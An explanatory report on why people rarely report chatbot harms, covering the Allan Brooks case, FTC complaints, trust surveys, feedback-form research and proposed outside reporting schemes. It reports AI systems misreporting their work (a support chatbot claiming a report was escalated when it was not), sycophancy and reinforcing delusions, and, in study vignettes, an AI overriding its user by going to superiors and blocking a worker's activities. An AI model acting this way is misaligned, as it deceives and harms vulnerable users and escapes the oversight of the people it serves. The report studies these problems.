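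A chatbot's invented follow-up can suppress reports without any loss of trust. Users who believe the chatbot have no reason to look for a form, because the right team already seems to have their report. If they later discover the truth, they have good reason to doubt the next confirmation, even if it is real. Brooks asked for a status update and got a detailed one, which is roughly what the gamers and social media users had wanted, but an update helps only if the system sending it has access to the report's actual status.

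### Where people complained instead

Some people complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and journalists have obtained two sets of these complaints through public records requests. Gizmodo asked for a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two sets may overlap, so adding the totals could count some complaints twice. The FTC removed names and other identifying details, and neither outlet could verify the claims.

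Many of the complaints have nothing to do with serious harm. In the text the FTC released to FedScoop, people wrote about repeated charges, subscriptions they couldn't cancel, deleted accounts, lost files and older models being withdrawn. One described a job scam on Telegram whose website merely used OpenAI's name. But the same file includes a complaint from a parent who had talked to ChatGPT after a son's funeral and wrote that it admitted joking about sexually assaulting a child.

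Six of the eight complaints Gizmodo published allege severe psychological harm to the writer or the writer's child. A person in Virginia had gone more than 24 hours without sleep, convinced by ChatGPT that assassins were after them. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. Gizmodo picked these complaints because they stood out, so they don't show how common such harm was among the 93 complaints.

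Some of the people who went to the FTC had been unable to reach the company. The mother in Utah had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a number. The person in Virginia demanded that a human at OpenAI get in touch and asked for the complaint to be treated as "a formal harm report", not feedback. Others had similar trouble over less serious matters. A customer in Taiwan who blamed ChatGPT's instructions for wiping his files said OpenAI provided no human support, and a Claude subscriber said Anthropic had not answered repeated messages about usage limits.

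These people saw little follow-up from the FTC either. A spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that the agency does not respond to each complaint. One person sent an "urgent follow-up" to an earlier complaint about OpenAI and noted that they had not received a confirmation number.

Very few of the people who might have had something to report went to the FTC. Irina Raicu, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, compared with 93 complaints of every kind in a year. The comparison is very rough, because most of those people may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT and many live outside the United States, but it suggests that the complaints are a tiny and unusual sample.

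Other people turned to one another. Brooks and a few others began talking on Reddit and founded the Human Line, a support group for people who have been through such crises and for their families. It had about 200 members by January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Brooks also told his story to the *New York Times* and sued OpenAI. One interviewee in the companion study left Nomi because its developers "got really confrontational" with people who raised legitimate problems on its Discord server.

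Outside pressure sometimes got quicker results. Four days after Doe sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until at least 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs. One FTC complainant wrote that OpenAI had stopped letting search engines list shared conversations "only after public backlash". People who follow such news could reasonably conclude that going to a journalist or a lawyer is more likely to get results than filling in a report form.

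The case for trust is stronger because users can choose between several channels, not only between reporting and silence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fix is worth 40 points to someone. The developer's form takes 4 points of effort and has a 5% chance of success, so using it is worth 0.05 × 40 − 4 = −2 points. Going to a lawyer takes 10 points of effort but has a 50% chance, so it is worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 points. Someone could therefore skip the easiest channel and still be acting sensibly, and a developer could receive few harm reports while journalists, courts and regulators receive more.

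### What the public thinks of AI companies

A user who has never reported anything has to rely mostly on the company's reputation. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compares the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek as of December 2025. None of the sites identified which staff, managers or board members were accountable for responsible AI, which makes it harder for users to hold a company to account when they report a problem.

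Surveys show this reputation is poor in the United States, although they measure it in different ways. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about confidence in American companies, and Gallup (2026) asked about trust in businesses generally. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives AI companies a separate net score, which is the share of people who trust them minus the share who distrust them.

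| Survey | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 24% some, 59% not too much or none |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The same | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
| Gallup, 2025 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% a lot or some |
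| Gallup, 2026 | The same | 27% a lot or some |
| Morning Consult, 2026 | Trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly | Net score of −14 |

AI companies scored higher in Morning Consult's survey than large technology companies (−18) or social media (−23). Only the respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores. In an opinion piece, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) writes that most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. That is closer to what the gamers meant when they talked about a developer's motives.

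None of these questions is about reporting. A person who doubts that companies use AI "responsibly" may be thinking of jobs, privacy or elections, and could still expect a decent reply from customer support. Gallup's question covers banks and shops that use AI as well as the companies that build it.

People who distrust companies won't necessarily go to a regulator, either. In the same Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 59% who felt that way about companies. If people took their complaints to whomever they trusted most, many would tell their families and not a company or regulator.

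### What the companies changed

OpenAI has mostly answered these criticisms by describing changes to ChatGPT. When *Fortune* asked about Adler's findings in October 2025, a spokesperson said that Brooks had used an earlier version and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) lists the improvements OpenAI named: referrals to professionals for people in distress, tighter safeguards around sensitive subjects and suggested pauses in long conversations. In its statement, OpenAI did not mention the support team's replies to Brooks.

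OpenAI gave a similar answer in June 2026, when a group of state attorneys general was investigating possible harm to users. It said ChatGPT now had a more protective experience for minors and people in difficult situations (Fortune, 2026). After the FTC began its inquiry into child safety, OpenAI also set up a committee of eight experts to advise it on users' mental well-being. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the complaints FedScoop obtained, and xAI did not respond.

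By June 2026, OpenAI was promising a receipt to people who used its reporting form, which is the clearest sign of better follow-up. If the company keeps that promise, anyone who repeats CCDH's test should get 20 receipts, whereas Mimi got one reply. A receipt would not have helped Brooks much, because he already knew his emails had arrived and wanted to know whether someone who could fix the problem had read them.

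Better safeguards may well matter more to users than better replies, because they can prevent the harm. They also make trends in reporting harder to interpret. If ChatGPT reinforces fewer delusions this year than last, OpenAI should receive fewer reports about delusions even if users' trust in the company hasn't changed.

### Whether poor follow-up led to fewer reports

This is good evidence that follow-up was poor, at least at OpenAI in 2025 and in some companion apps, but much weaker evidence that poor follow-up made people report less. CCDH's test can't show that, because Mimi was not a real user who could be discouraged from reporting. The surveys can't show it either, because nobody asked the respondents whether they had ever reported anything.

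Brooks at first did the opposite of what the argument predicts. Each unhelpful reply led him to write again, with more detail and evidence. He may have expected the next message to work better, or he may have cared enough about protecting others to try even if the chance of success was small. In his first email, he wrote that he feared other people "may not be as lucky". The person who wrote to the FTC twice also sent the second report after getting no response to the first. In the short run, poor follow-up can increase the number of reports a company receives, because people repeat themselves.

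Some people had reported elsewhere before the developer let them down. When Doe wrote to OpenAI, she had already given her evidence to the FBI and the San Francisco police, and she copied both into the email. Most people would use several channels at once if someone were threatening them. The mother in Utah never found OpenAI's reporting system, so she had not lost faith in it. Her complaint fits the view that access comes first at least as well as the view that trust does.

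The Nomi user who quit after seeing how the developers treated people who raised problems comes closest to showing the predicted effect. But someone who leaves an app is no longer exposed to harm from it. If dissatisfied users quit, the developer will receive fewer reports even if the remaining users report harm at the same rate. To support the claim about trust, the user would have to stay, suffer another harm and decide not to report it because of what happened before.

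Users have also seen complaints work. Brooks's lawyers note that OpenAI said it rolled back its overly flattering April 2025 update after users reported the problem. Users who complained had some reason to expect the company to listen again, although the rollback did not protect Brooks a few weeks later.

A supporter of the trust view can reply that all of this evidence leaves out the people who matter most. Brooks and Doe are known because they persisted, and the FTC's files contain only people who complained to somebody. Eom and colleagues spoke to people in online communities who were willing to discuss their companions with a researcher. People who sent one report, heard nothing and gave up are unlikely to appear in any of these sources, and so are people who never reported because a friend had said it was pointless.

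## The case that finding and understanding the channel comes first

People who say nothing after an AI product harms them may have no opinion about the developer. Before trust can matter, they have to notice the harm, find somewhere to report it and explain what happened. On this view, most people drop out during those steps, before they consider whether the company will act.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people. Of these, 200 recognise the harm, 100 of those 200 find a reporting channel, and 50 of those 100 can describe the problem. If 80% of the 50 think a report is worthwhile, the company receives 40 reports. Perfect trust would raise that to 50, but doubling the share who recognise the harm would raise it to 80 if the other shares stayed the same. No one has measured these shares for a real product, but researchers have studied the steps separately and found that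 people have trouble with each of them.

### Noticing the harm

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) suggests that people can think of bad behaviour by AI, but often only when someone asks. Banks interviewed 28 adults who were not AI experts. Only about a third mentioned any bad behaviour when asked general questions about what chatbots are and how people use them, while all but two gave an example when asked directly how AI can be bad.

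Banks then showed them seven invented conversations and asked whether the AI's behaviour was good or bad.

| What the AI did | Participants who called it bad, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Gave chaotic, illogical advice on writing a paper | 25 |
| Blocked a worker's leisure activities for 48 hours | 21 |
| Won three suspicious coin tosses for charity donations | 20 |
| Bypassed its user and went to military superiors | 20 |
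| Demoralised someone who had asked for a confidence boost | 16 |
| Invented facts about a holiday destination | 15 |
| Revealed that it used the person's chats to improve itself and its profitability | 6 |

Nearly everyone objected to the useless writing advice. Far fewer objected when the AI told someone who was already feeling low that it might not be worth trying any more, and some thought the real mistake was using an AI as a therapist. Four people approved of the holiday advice, which included a hotel inside a volcano, because they hadn't noticed it was false.

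Participants also tended to blame the person in the conversation for writing poor prompts or for continuing it. Several said they would leave or switch to another model. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to send a report, however much they trust the developer. But Banks asked people to judge fictional scenes and did not ask whether they would report them, and a person with mixed feelings might still press a report button.

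Real conversations provide stronger evidence that people overlook harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, and 0.048%, or roughly 700 conversations, showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief.

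In one group of about 50 such cases, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and other distorted versions of reality. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included financial losses and legal trouble. Most of these users said they still held their beliefs and expressed no regret. They had suffered serious harm but didn't think they had anything to report. Allan Brooks was in the same position until his delusion ended.

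Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, did so much less often than average. People who realised something had gone wrong were much more willing to rate the conversation badly.

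This comparison supports the access view because the users all rated the same company's product with the same buttons, and their ratings seem to have depended on whether they had recognised the problem. However, the evidence is limited because the researchers studied ratings rather than harm reports. They also examined each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who came to regret one a week later.

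People may even prefer behaviour that is bad for them. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with three AI systems. One was sycophantic (it flattered and agreed with them), one was neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective AI 3.66 for respect on average and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47.

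Some users do notice. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), people voiced serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9.5% of the online discussions studied, including that it validated harmful thoughts. Other users welcomed the validation and felt it had helped them.

Harm can also build up slowly. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, gives the example of a user who at first enjoys food recommendations based on their culture but later sees them as stereotyping. Another person from the same background might never mind. Cha's example is an argument, not a measurement, but it shows why a company can't always decide in advance what users will experience as harm. By the time the user objects, the recommendations may be spread over months of conversations,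 none of which looks harmful alone.

Public complaints are consistent with this. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Users most often described failures of accuracy and reliability, which are relatively easy to spot. Such failures may also be more common than serious harm, so the posts can't show how much harm people missed.

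### Finding somewhere to report it

Frik and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay to study how easily people can give feedback on AI. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including chatbots, search summaries and shopping assistants. As of March 2025, eight had no dedicated feedback mechanism. The other 32 had one, but it was often a slightly modified form for rating general satisfaction or reporting bugs.

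Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and privacy specialists, assessed some of the products. Each reviewed three, using 11 criteria such as whether the starting point was obvious and whether users could raise ethical problems. The researchers then designed their own feedback tool and tested a clickable prototype with 13 eBay customers aged 36 to 70.

In the tests, each customer watched a video of an eBay AI feature and imagined having a problem with it, such as a biased or offensive answer. They then showed the researchers how they would tell eBay, thinking aloud. When the answer was merely unhelpful, they readily chose the thumbs-down. But some with more serious problems passed over the thumbs at first, especially if they assumed the thumbs were only for voting. They searched the menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. Some expected to tell the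 chatbot directly, as Brooks had tried.

A user can therefore see a reporting channel and still conclude that there isn't one. The thumbs buttons opened a form that covered serious problems, but people had to press what looked like a rating button to find it. ChatGPT's safety option is also behind the thumbs-down button.

Even people who opened the form did not always find an option for reporting harm. The products' lists of ready-made options all covered answer quality, but only some covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some companies put these options below the top level of the menu. Frik and colleagues point out that without such an option, users may not realise that the company wants to hear about harm.

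Customers also had trouble with the wording. They mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, not harassment or bullying, and several doubted they could judge whether something broke privacy or copyright law. The researchers recommend broader labels, such as "Inappropriate or harmful" and "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", so that people can report a problem without first working out exactly what kind it is.

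On phones, a few products showed the feedback option only after a long press, and some had no option even though their websites did. Most text products let users comment on a single answer, but far fewer accepted comments on a whole chat. Commenting on one answer is poorly suited to reporting the slow harms Cha describes, or to a parent whose teenager has talked to a chatbot for weeks.

An older study, Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024), suggests that the design of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons has long drawn attention away from harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it asked for feedback on harmful answers and ran a competition with prizes of $500 in credits. But Cooper and Zafiroglu, who surveyed 526 people in May 2023 and analysed the buttons, concluded that the design encouraged quick, frequent comments on performance and discouraged discussion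 among users.

In the eBay tests, the harm was imaginary, the setting was online shopping, and the researchers had asked everyone to report something. The tests therefore show where people hesitate, but not how many give up. Two of the four authors work for eBay, which funded the other two and plans to use a version of the prototype. The outside researchers ran the customer tests to reduce the risk of bias.

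### Explaining what went wrong

People who notice harm and find the form may still struggle to describe the problem. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first asked 11 people to look for harmful results from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. All 11 struggled to explain which part of a picture was harmful and why, even when they sensed that something was wrong. One compared pictures of "Rich People" and "Poor People" and saw that the poor people all dressed in the same style, but didn't know how to say what was wrong with that.

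The researchers then built WeAudit, a website that helps people find and report such problems. They tested it with 45 university students, who received a short introduction to AI bias and then spent 40 minutes searching for harmful pictures. The students could compare the results of two descriptions side by side, look back at earlier pictures and read examples of problems that experts had found.

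When students wanted to report something, the form asked them:

- what they had observed
- why it could be harmful, and to whom
- what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed

The last question was there mainly because people often reveal what bothers them when they describe a solution. Students could also label the type of harm and the group affected, and tick a box if the problem concerned their own identity.

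They submitted 164 reports, and 31 of the 45 said the structure helped them express their thoughts or understand the harm. AI professionals who read the reports particularly valued the answers about why something was harmful and to whom, which they could not have learned from a thumbs-down.

Comparison also helped students notice harm. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside much higher-quality pictures of "Indian people". About 74% of the reports involved comparing descriptions. Ordinary chatbot users seldom have anything to compare an answer with, though Brooks did after he consulted Gemini.

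Even with this support, dozens of reports remained hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the form didn't ask how someone would use the picture. One student struggled to say who might be harmed without knowing this. The researchers also recruited 84 people online to check the reports. On average, about 80% of checkers said they could understand why the reporter considered the result harmful, and when they disagreed, the usual reason was unclear writing.

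In a few cases, most checkers did not understand a report that everyone on the research team understood. The researchers suggest that these reports may have come from people in marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. A report can therefore seem confused because the reader lacks the relevant experience, and no form can entirely prevent this.

The study had no comparison group with a plain text box, so it can't show how much the questions improved the reports. The students also knew they were looking for harm and had seen examples of it. They took more than 12 minutes on average to submit their first report, far longer than most people would spend on a chatbot's feedback form. A frightened user might write less clearly than these students, although a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm would probably be easier to explain than a subtle visual stereotype.

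### How a form affects trust

The eBay tests contain some evidence for the trust view. Some customers saw the value of giving feedback but doubted that anyone would read it or fix the problem. After trying the prototype, participants said they were more confident that the company paid attention to users, because the tool seemed designed specifically for AI, even though the researchers hadn't changed eBay's record or promised anyone a reply.

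Smaller details had similar effects. Several customers said that a brief thank-you message made them think eBay would take their feedback seriously. They also thought the company was more likely to use a report if the form had both ready-made options, which would help staff send the report to the right team, and a text box for details. A few found a small text box less inviting because it seemed meant for a short answer.

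If users judge a company partly by its reporting form, access and trust are hard to separate. A buried option for reporting harm is hard to find, and it also suggests that the company would rather not hear about harm. Someone who trusts the company may search for longer, while someone who doesn't may give up at the first confusing menu and say they couldn't find the form. A survey that asked people why they hadn't reported could easily record that they couldn't find the form when the real reason was distrust.

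But the evidence for this reply is thin, because it comes from what some of 13 people said after trying a prototype in an interview, when none of them had a real problem or was waiting for an answer. A good form might raise expectations that the company later fails to meet. Better labels would not have changed the replies Brooks got from OpenAI.

The reply also doesn't apply to people who haven't recognised the harm, because trust and access can reinforce each other only once a person knows that something is wrong. The users who still believed in conspiracies after talking to Claude had no reason to open a form, so the form's design could not influence them.

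### The cost of making reports easy

An easier form brings in more reports, but many will be trivial, vague or false, as some of the gamers' reports were. AI users could press a button for reporting harm because a chatbot refused a request or gave an answer they disliked.

Frik and colleagues accept this risk and recommend keeping every detail optional. If people think they have to write an explanation, they may leave without sending anything, and the researchers consider a bare thumbs-down better than silence. But one customer warned that "optional" can mean "you're off the hook", and several wondered what eBay would learn from a form that required nothing. Many also said they probably wouldn't attach a screenshot, however, so a company that demands evidence would lose some reports.

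The AI professionals interviewed for WeAudit worried about separating useful reports from noise. They have no set of correct answers to check reports against, and an unusual report may be a mistake or the only warning from a small group of users. A company that acts only on what most people agree about may discard that warning. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes combining individual reports to reveal patterns. Twenty vague complaints about the same behaviour might then justify an investigation, even if no single one would.

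Whether easier reporting helps depends on how well the company sorts the reports it receives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff can read 500 reports a month. A demanding form brings in 100, of which 40 describe serious harm, and staff find all 40 because they read every report. An easy button brings in 2,000, of which 100 are serious. If staff pick 500 of those at random, they will find about 25 serious reports, fewer than the 40 they found with the demanding form.

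Now suppose the easy form has a clear harm option, and 400 people choose it, including 80 of the 100 with serious reports. Staff can read all 400 reports and find those 80. The option helps users find the right place and helps staff decide what to read first, but only if users understand the label. If they think "unsafe" refers only to physical danger, reports of harassment will end up among the other 1,600.

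Frik and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the thumbs for quick feedback and adding a separate "Report a problem" option in the menu, where some customers had looked for one. When a flag was right beside the thumbs, people were unsure how it differed from a thumbs-down. A company could ask for more detail on the separate route without burdening everyone who dislikes an answer. The researchers have not tested this arrangement in a live product, so nobody yet knows how many additional serious reports it would bring in.

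## The case for reporting to someone other than the developer

A company that receives a harm report about its own chatbot has to decide whether the product was at fault. If it decides the product was at fault, it may pay for a fix, lose users and give a future plaintiff useful evidence. If it decides the user misused the product, it avoids almost all of these consequences. Even honest staff work under that pressure, and a user who suspects this has a reason to report to someone else.

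Advocates of outside reporting can agree that users distrust AI companies and still reject the usual remedy of receipts and status pages. These would make a company's decisions easier to follow, but the company would still make them. Allan Brooks, for example, reported psychological harm to the company he later sued over that harm.

The developer's conflict of interest can also limit what others learn from the reports. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, four University of California researchers warn that a developer that runs its own reporting system could ignore the findings or avoid accountability by withholding them.

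An outside body can also see patterns that no single company can. Suppose the chatbots of five companies each persuade four people to stop taking their medication. Each company receives four reports and may attribute them to unusual users. A body that receives all 20 can see that the products share a fault. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. For example, Bommasani and colleagues note that a technique for getting past one model's safeguards often works on many others.

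### Turning complaints into evidence

Aggregated individual reporting combines separate complaints to reveal patterns. It needs a specific system (such as ChatGPT) to report on, an organisation to run the scheme, and a definition of who may report. For ChatGPT, that could include users' friends and families, so a mother who found a harmful conversation on her son's phone could report it.

The organisation first collects reports, at any time and not just during a study. A report might describe a single answer or something that developed over weeks. In one of the researchers' examples, a model has been calling someone's partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. Staff or software then group the reports by what they have in common, such as the type of failure, the model version or the user's age.

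The next step is to test whether a group of reports is larger than expected. For example, suppose that 10% of a chatbot's users are under 18, and that 30 of 100 reports about encouragement to self-harm concern under-18s. If harm and reporting were equally common at every age, about 10 of the 100 reports would concern under-18s, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Thirty is more than six standard deviations above 10, so chance is a very poor explanation.

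But parents may report more readily than adult users. If harm to a teenager is three times as likely to lead to a report, the expected share of reports involving teenagers is (0.1 × 3) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 25%, and 30 out of 100 is no longer surprising. So the organisation has to assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups, or investigate a sample of reports to find out.

A reporting system also has to avoid false alarms. Someone who checks the figures after every new report will eventually see a cluster that arose by chance. An earlier paper on discrimination in lending, by some of the same researchers, uses a sequential test to keep the overall risk of a false alarm low no matter how often anyone checks.

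The last step is to act, and the options depend on who runs the scheme. A developer can return to an earlier version of the model. A hospital that uses AI to write medical notes can warn its doctors about the errors the software tends to make and press the supplier to fix them. An outside body can investigate further, publish its findings or gather evidence for a lawsuit.

The researchers compare two problems with ChatGPT to show why grouping reports matters. Complaints about the flattering April 2025 update spread quickly on Twitter, where likes and retweets showed how many people agreed, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation. Those posts led to magazine and newspaper stories but no comparable response from OpenAI. The researchers suspect that separate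 personal stories were easier to treat as isolated cases, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix.

Outsiders have occasionally gathered such evidence without a company's help. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation asked YouTube users to install a browser extension and report videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations led to a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. The FairFare project collected pay records from ride-hailing drivers, and its statistics helped them organise and directly affected legislation.

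As of June 2026, the researchers knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They also have doubts about their own proposal. People may not know that they can report, or may find it too much trouble. Others may flood the scheme with complaints to damage a product, as happens with online reviews. Even if the scheme finds a fault, the developer may not have to fix it.

Counting reports can mislead, even if the reports are good. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a rising total may mean that people report more readily, that more people use the product or that each use has become more dangerous. They recommend estimating harm and use separately. If harmful answers rise from 100 to 150 while relevant conversations rise from 10,000 to 20,000, the rate of harm falls from 1% to 0.75%.

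A search of the AI Incident Database looked for conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. It found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The two entries for 2024 were individual suicides. The 12 for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, apparently largely because a few entries covered many people at once. One of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Public records like these can show that a harm occurs at several companies, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs.

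### One form for many recipients

Someone who wants to tell an outside body about a fault must first work out which one. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know how to report to OpenAI or Anthropic, and that even more did not know of the organisations that coordinate responses to software flaws. The information requested varies widely across the 12 reporting systems in their survey. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while a form from MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

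The proposed solution is FLARE-AI, a single form whose reports can go to many recipients. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because holding or submitting the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise it shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are required, and a full report can have about 30.

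The reporter can download the report or send it to several recipients at once, chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model involved. Anyone can use the form without giving a name, and it accepts every type of flaw, including harm that has already happened. The mother could describe what the chatbot told her son and send the same report to the developer and a public database.

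However, Longpre and colleagues designed the form mainly with specialists. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws. Even these testers found some terms unclear and wanted an "unknown" option. A frightened parent would probably have more trouble. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports.

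FLARE-AI also adds little visible follow-up. It stores no copy of a report by default, so it cannot show the sender a status, and any answer has to come from the recipients. It does not prepare reports in the format a particular regulator requires, although some recipients can forward them.

Sidhu and colleagues also want more consistent reports, and propose a standard template and guidelines for how companies should monitor their products. Some of the existing templates they compare would suit the public badly. A European Commission template has fields for a product's serial or batch number and its software version, which a company can look up but a chatbot user usually can't. A parent would be more likely to know the details in the OECD's template, which covers how people were using the system and whether groups such as children were harmed.

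They also ask what an incident report is for. The mother's account and a rough date would be enough if a report only has to alert someone to an event worth investigating, but hardly any user could complete one that has to explain why the system failed. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help members of the public without technical knowledge report incidents, even though some researchers want to encourage them to do so.

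### What vaccines and aviation offer as models

Americans have reported possible vaccine injuries to the government for decades. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients, parents and doctors can use it, and they don't have to show that the vaccine caused the problem. Officials leave names out of the data they publish. People who file a report get a reference number and sometimes a request for more information, but they aren't told whether the vaccine caused the problem.

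VAERS works because analysts look for events that appear more often than expected. In the early months of Covid-19 vaccination, doctors noticed separate cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men, a pattern no single patient or doctor could have seen. The University of California researchers argue that officials could have confirmed the pattern sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

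Pilots often have to report their own mistakes, so aviation has a reporting system run by an agency that can't penalise them. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying and can penalise pilots. This gives pilots less to fear from telling NASA the truth. NASA staff remove identifying details from each report and send the pilot a dated slip as proof of filing. The regulator will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA also sends out safety alerts and publishes lessons from the reports in a newsletter, so pilots can see that somebody reads them.

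AI users seldom need that sort of immunity, because their reports are usually about what the product did. Some might still want protection, such as those who asked the chatbot for something illegal or fear losing their account. The separation of roles is easier to copy. A body that neither sells the product nor punishes the people who report has less reason to dismiss their reports.

Both systems cover risks that regulators and industry both want to reduce, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that adverse event reporting works best for such risks. AI may lack this advantage. Airlines lose customers after a crash, so they have a strong interest in preventing the next one, but a chatbot company that makes its product less flattering or discourages long conversations may lose users to a rival. Bommasani and colleagues also cite evidence that many vaccine reactions go unreported even where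 the law requires a report, so an official channel does not guarantee that people use it.

They recommend requiring developers to report harm and letting users report it voluntarily. User reports would add information and help the agency check what companies report. If users described 50 suicide attempts after conversations with one chatbot and its developer had reported two, the agency would have reason to question the developer. They recommend starting with a narrow list of harms because agencies in other fields have sometimes received so many minor reports that they missed the important ones.

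The mother would not get much of an answer about her own case from either VAERS or the aviation system. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a better model for that. It passes a customer's complaint to the bank, which has to respond. The University of California researchers consider this approach too focused on individual cases, and as far as they knew, the complaints had not led to wider enforcement or new laws. But academics have found troubling trends in the same data, so one agency could get each person a reply and also look for patterns. An AI version could forward the mother's report to OpenAI, set a deadline and keep a copy of the reply.

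### What the law requires in December 2026

California lets the public report directly to the state, but only about extreme events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to give developers and the public a way to report a "critical safety incident". The portal is open, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* says the public can use it confidentially. Their reports must include the date, what happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved a company's internal use of its model.

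Almost no report about a chatbot conversation would qualify under California's first AI safety law, because the law defines what counts so narrowly. For example, harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The law did not even apply to a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

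Even someone with a qualifying incident has no right to a reply. The office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. By contrast, if an employee whose job includes handling catastrophic risks anonymously warns a large developer about one, the company must provide monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. The statute also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a way for people to contact them, but it doesn't require them to answer.

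The public will learn little about these reports. The law exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the versions state legislators see may omit what companies consider trade secrets. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary without names, but it will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so an unread report from the public would not appear.

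California may widen these rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend measures that include expanding incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). His office announced the next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Users gain no new rights until the state turns the recommendations into binding rules.

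Other states have focused on chatbots. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026 (*AI Chatbots*, 2026). Most of the proposals it reviewed would require companies to report to the state, for example by submitting annual figures on safety and adverse incidents. One unsuccessful Virginia bill would have required a way for users to report incidents and a public, anonymous catalogue of them. Another would have given companies 15 days to tell the attorney general about any death, suicide attempt or severe injury they knew to be linked to their chatbot. The commission suggests that companies also send Virginia's mental health department an annual report on user complaints.

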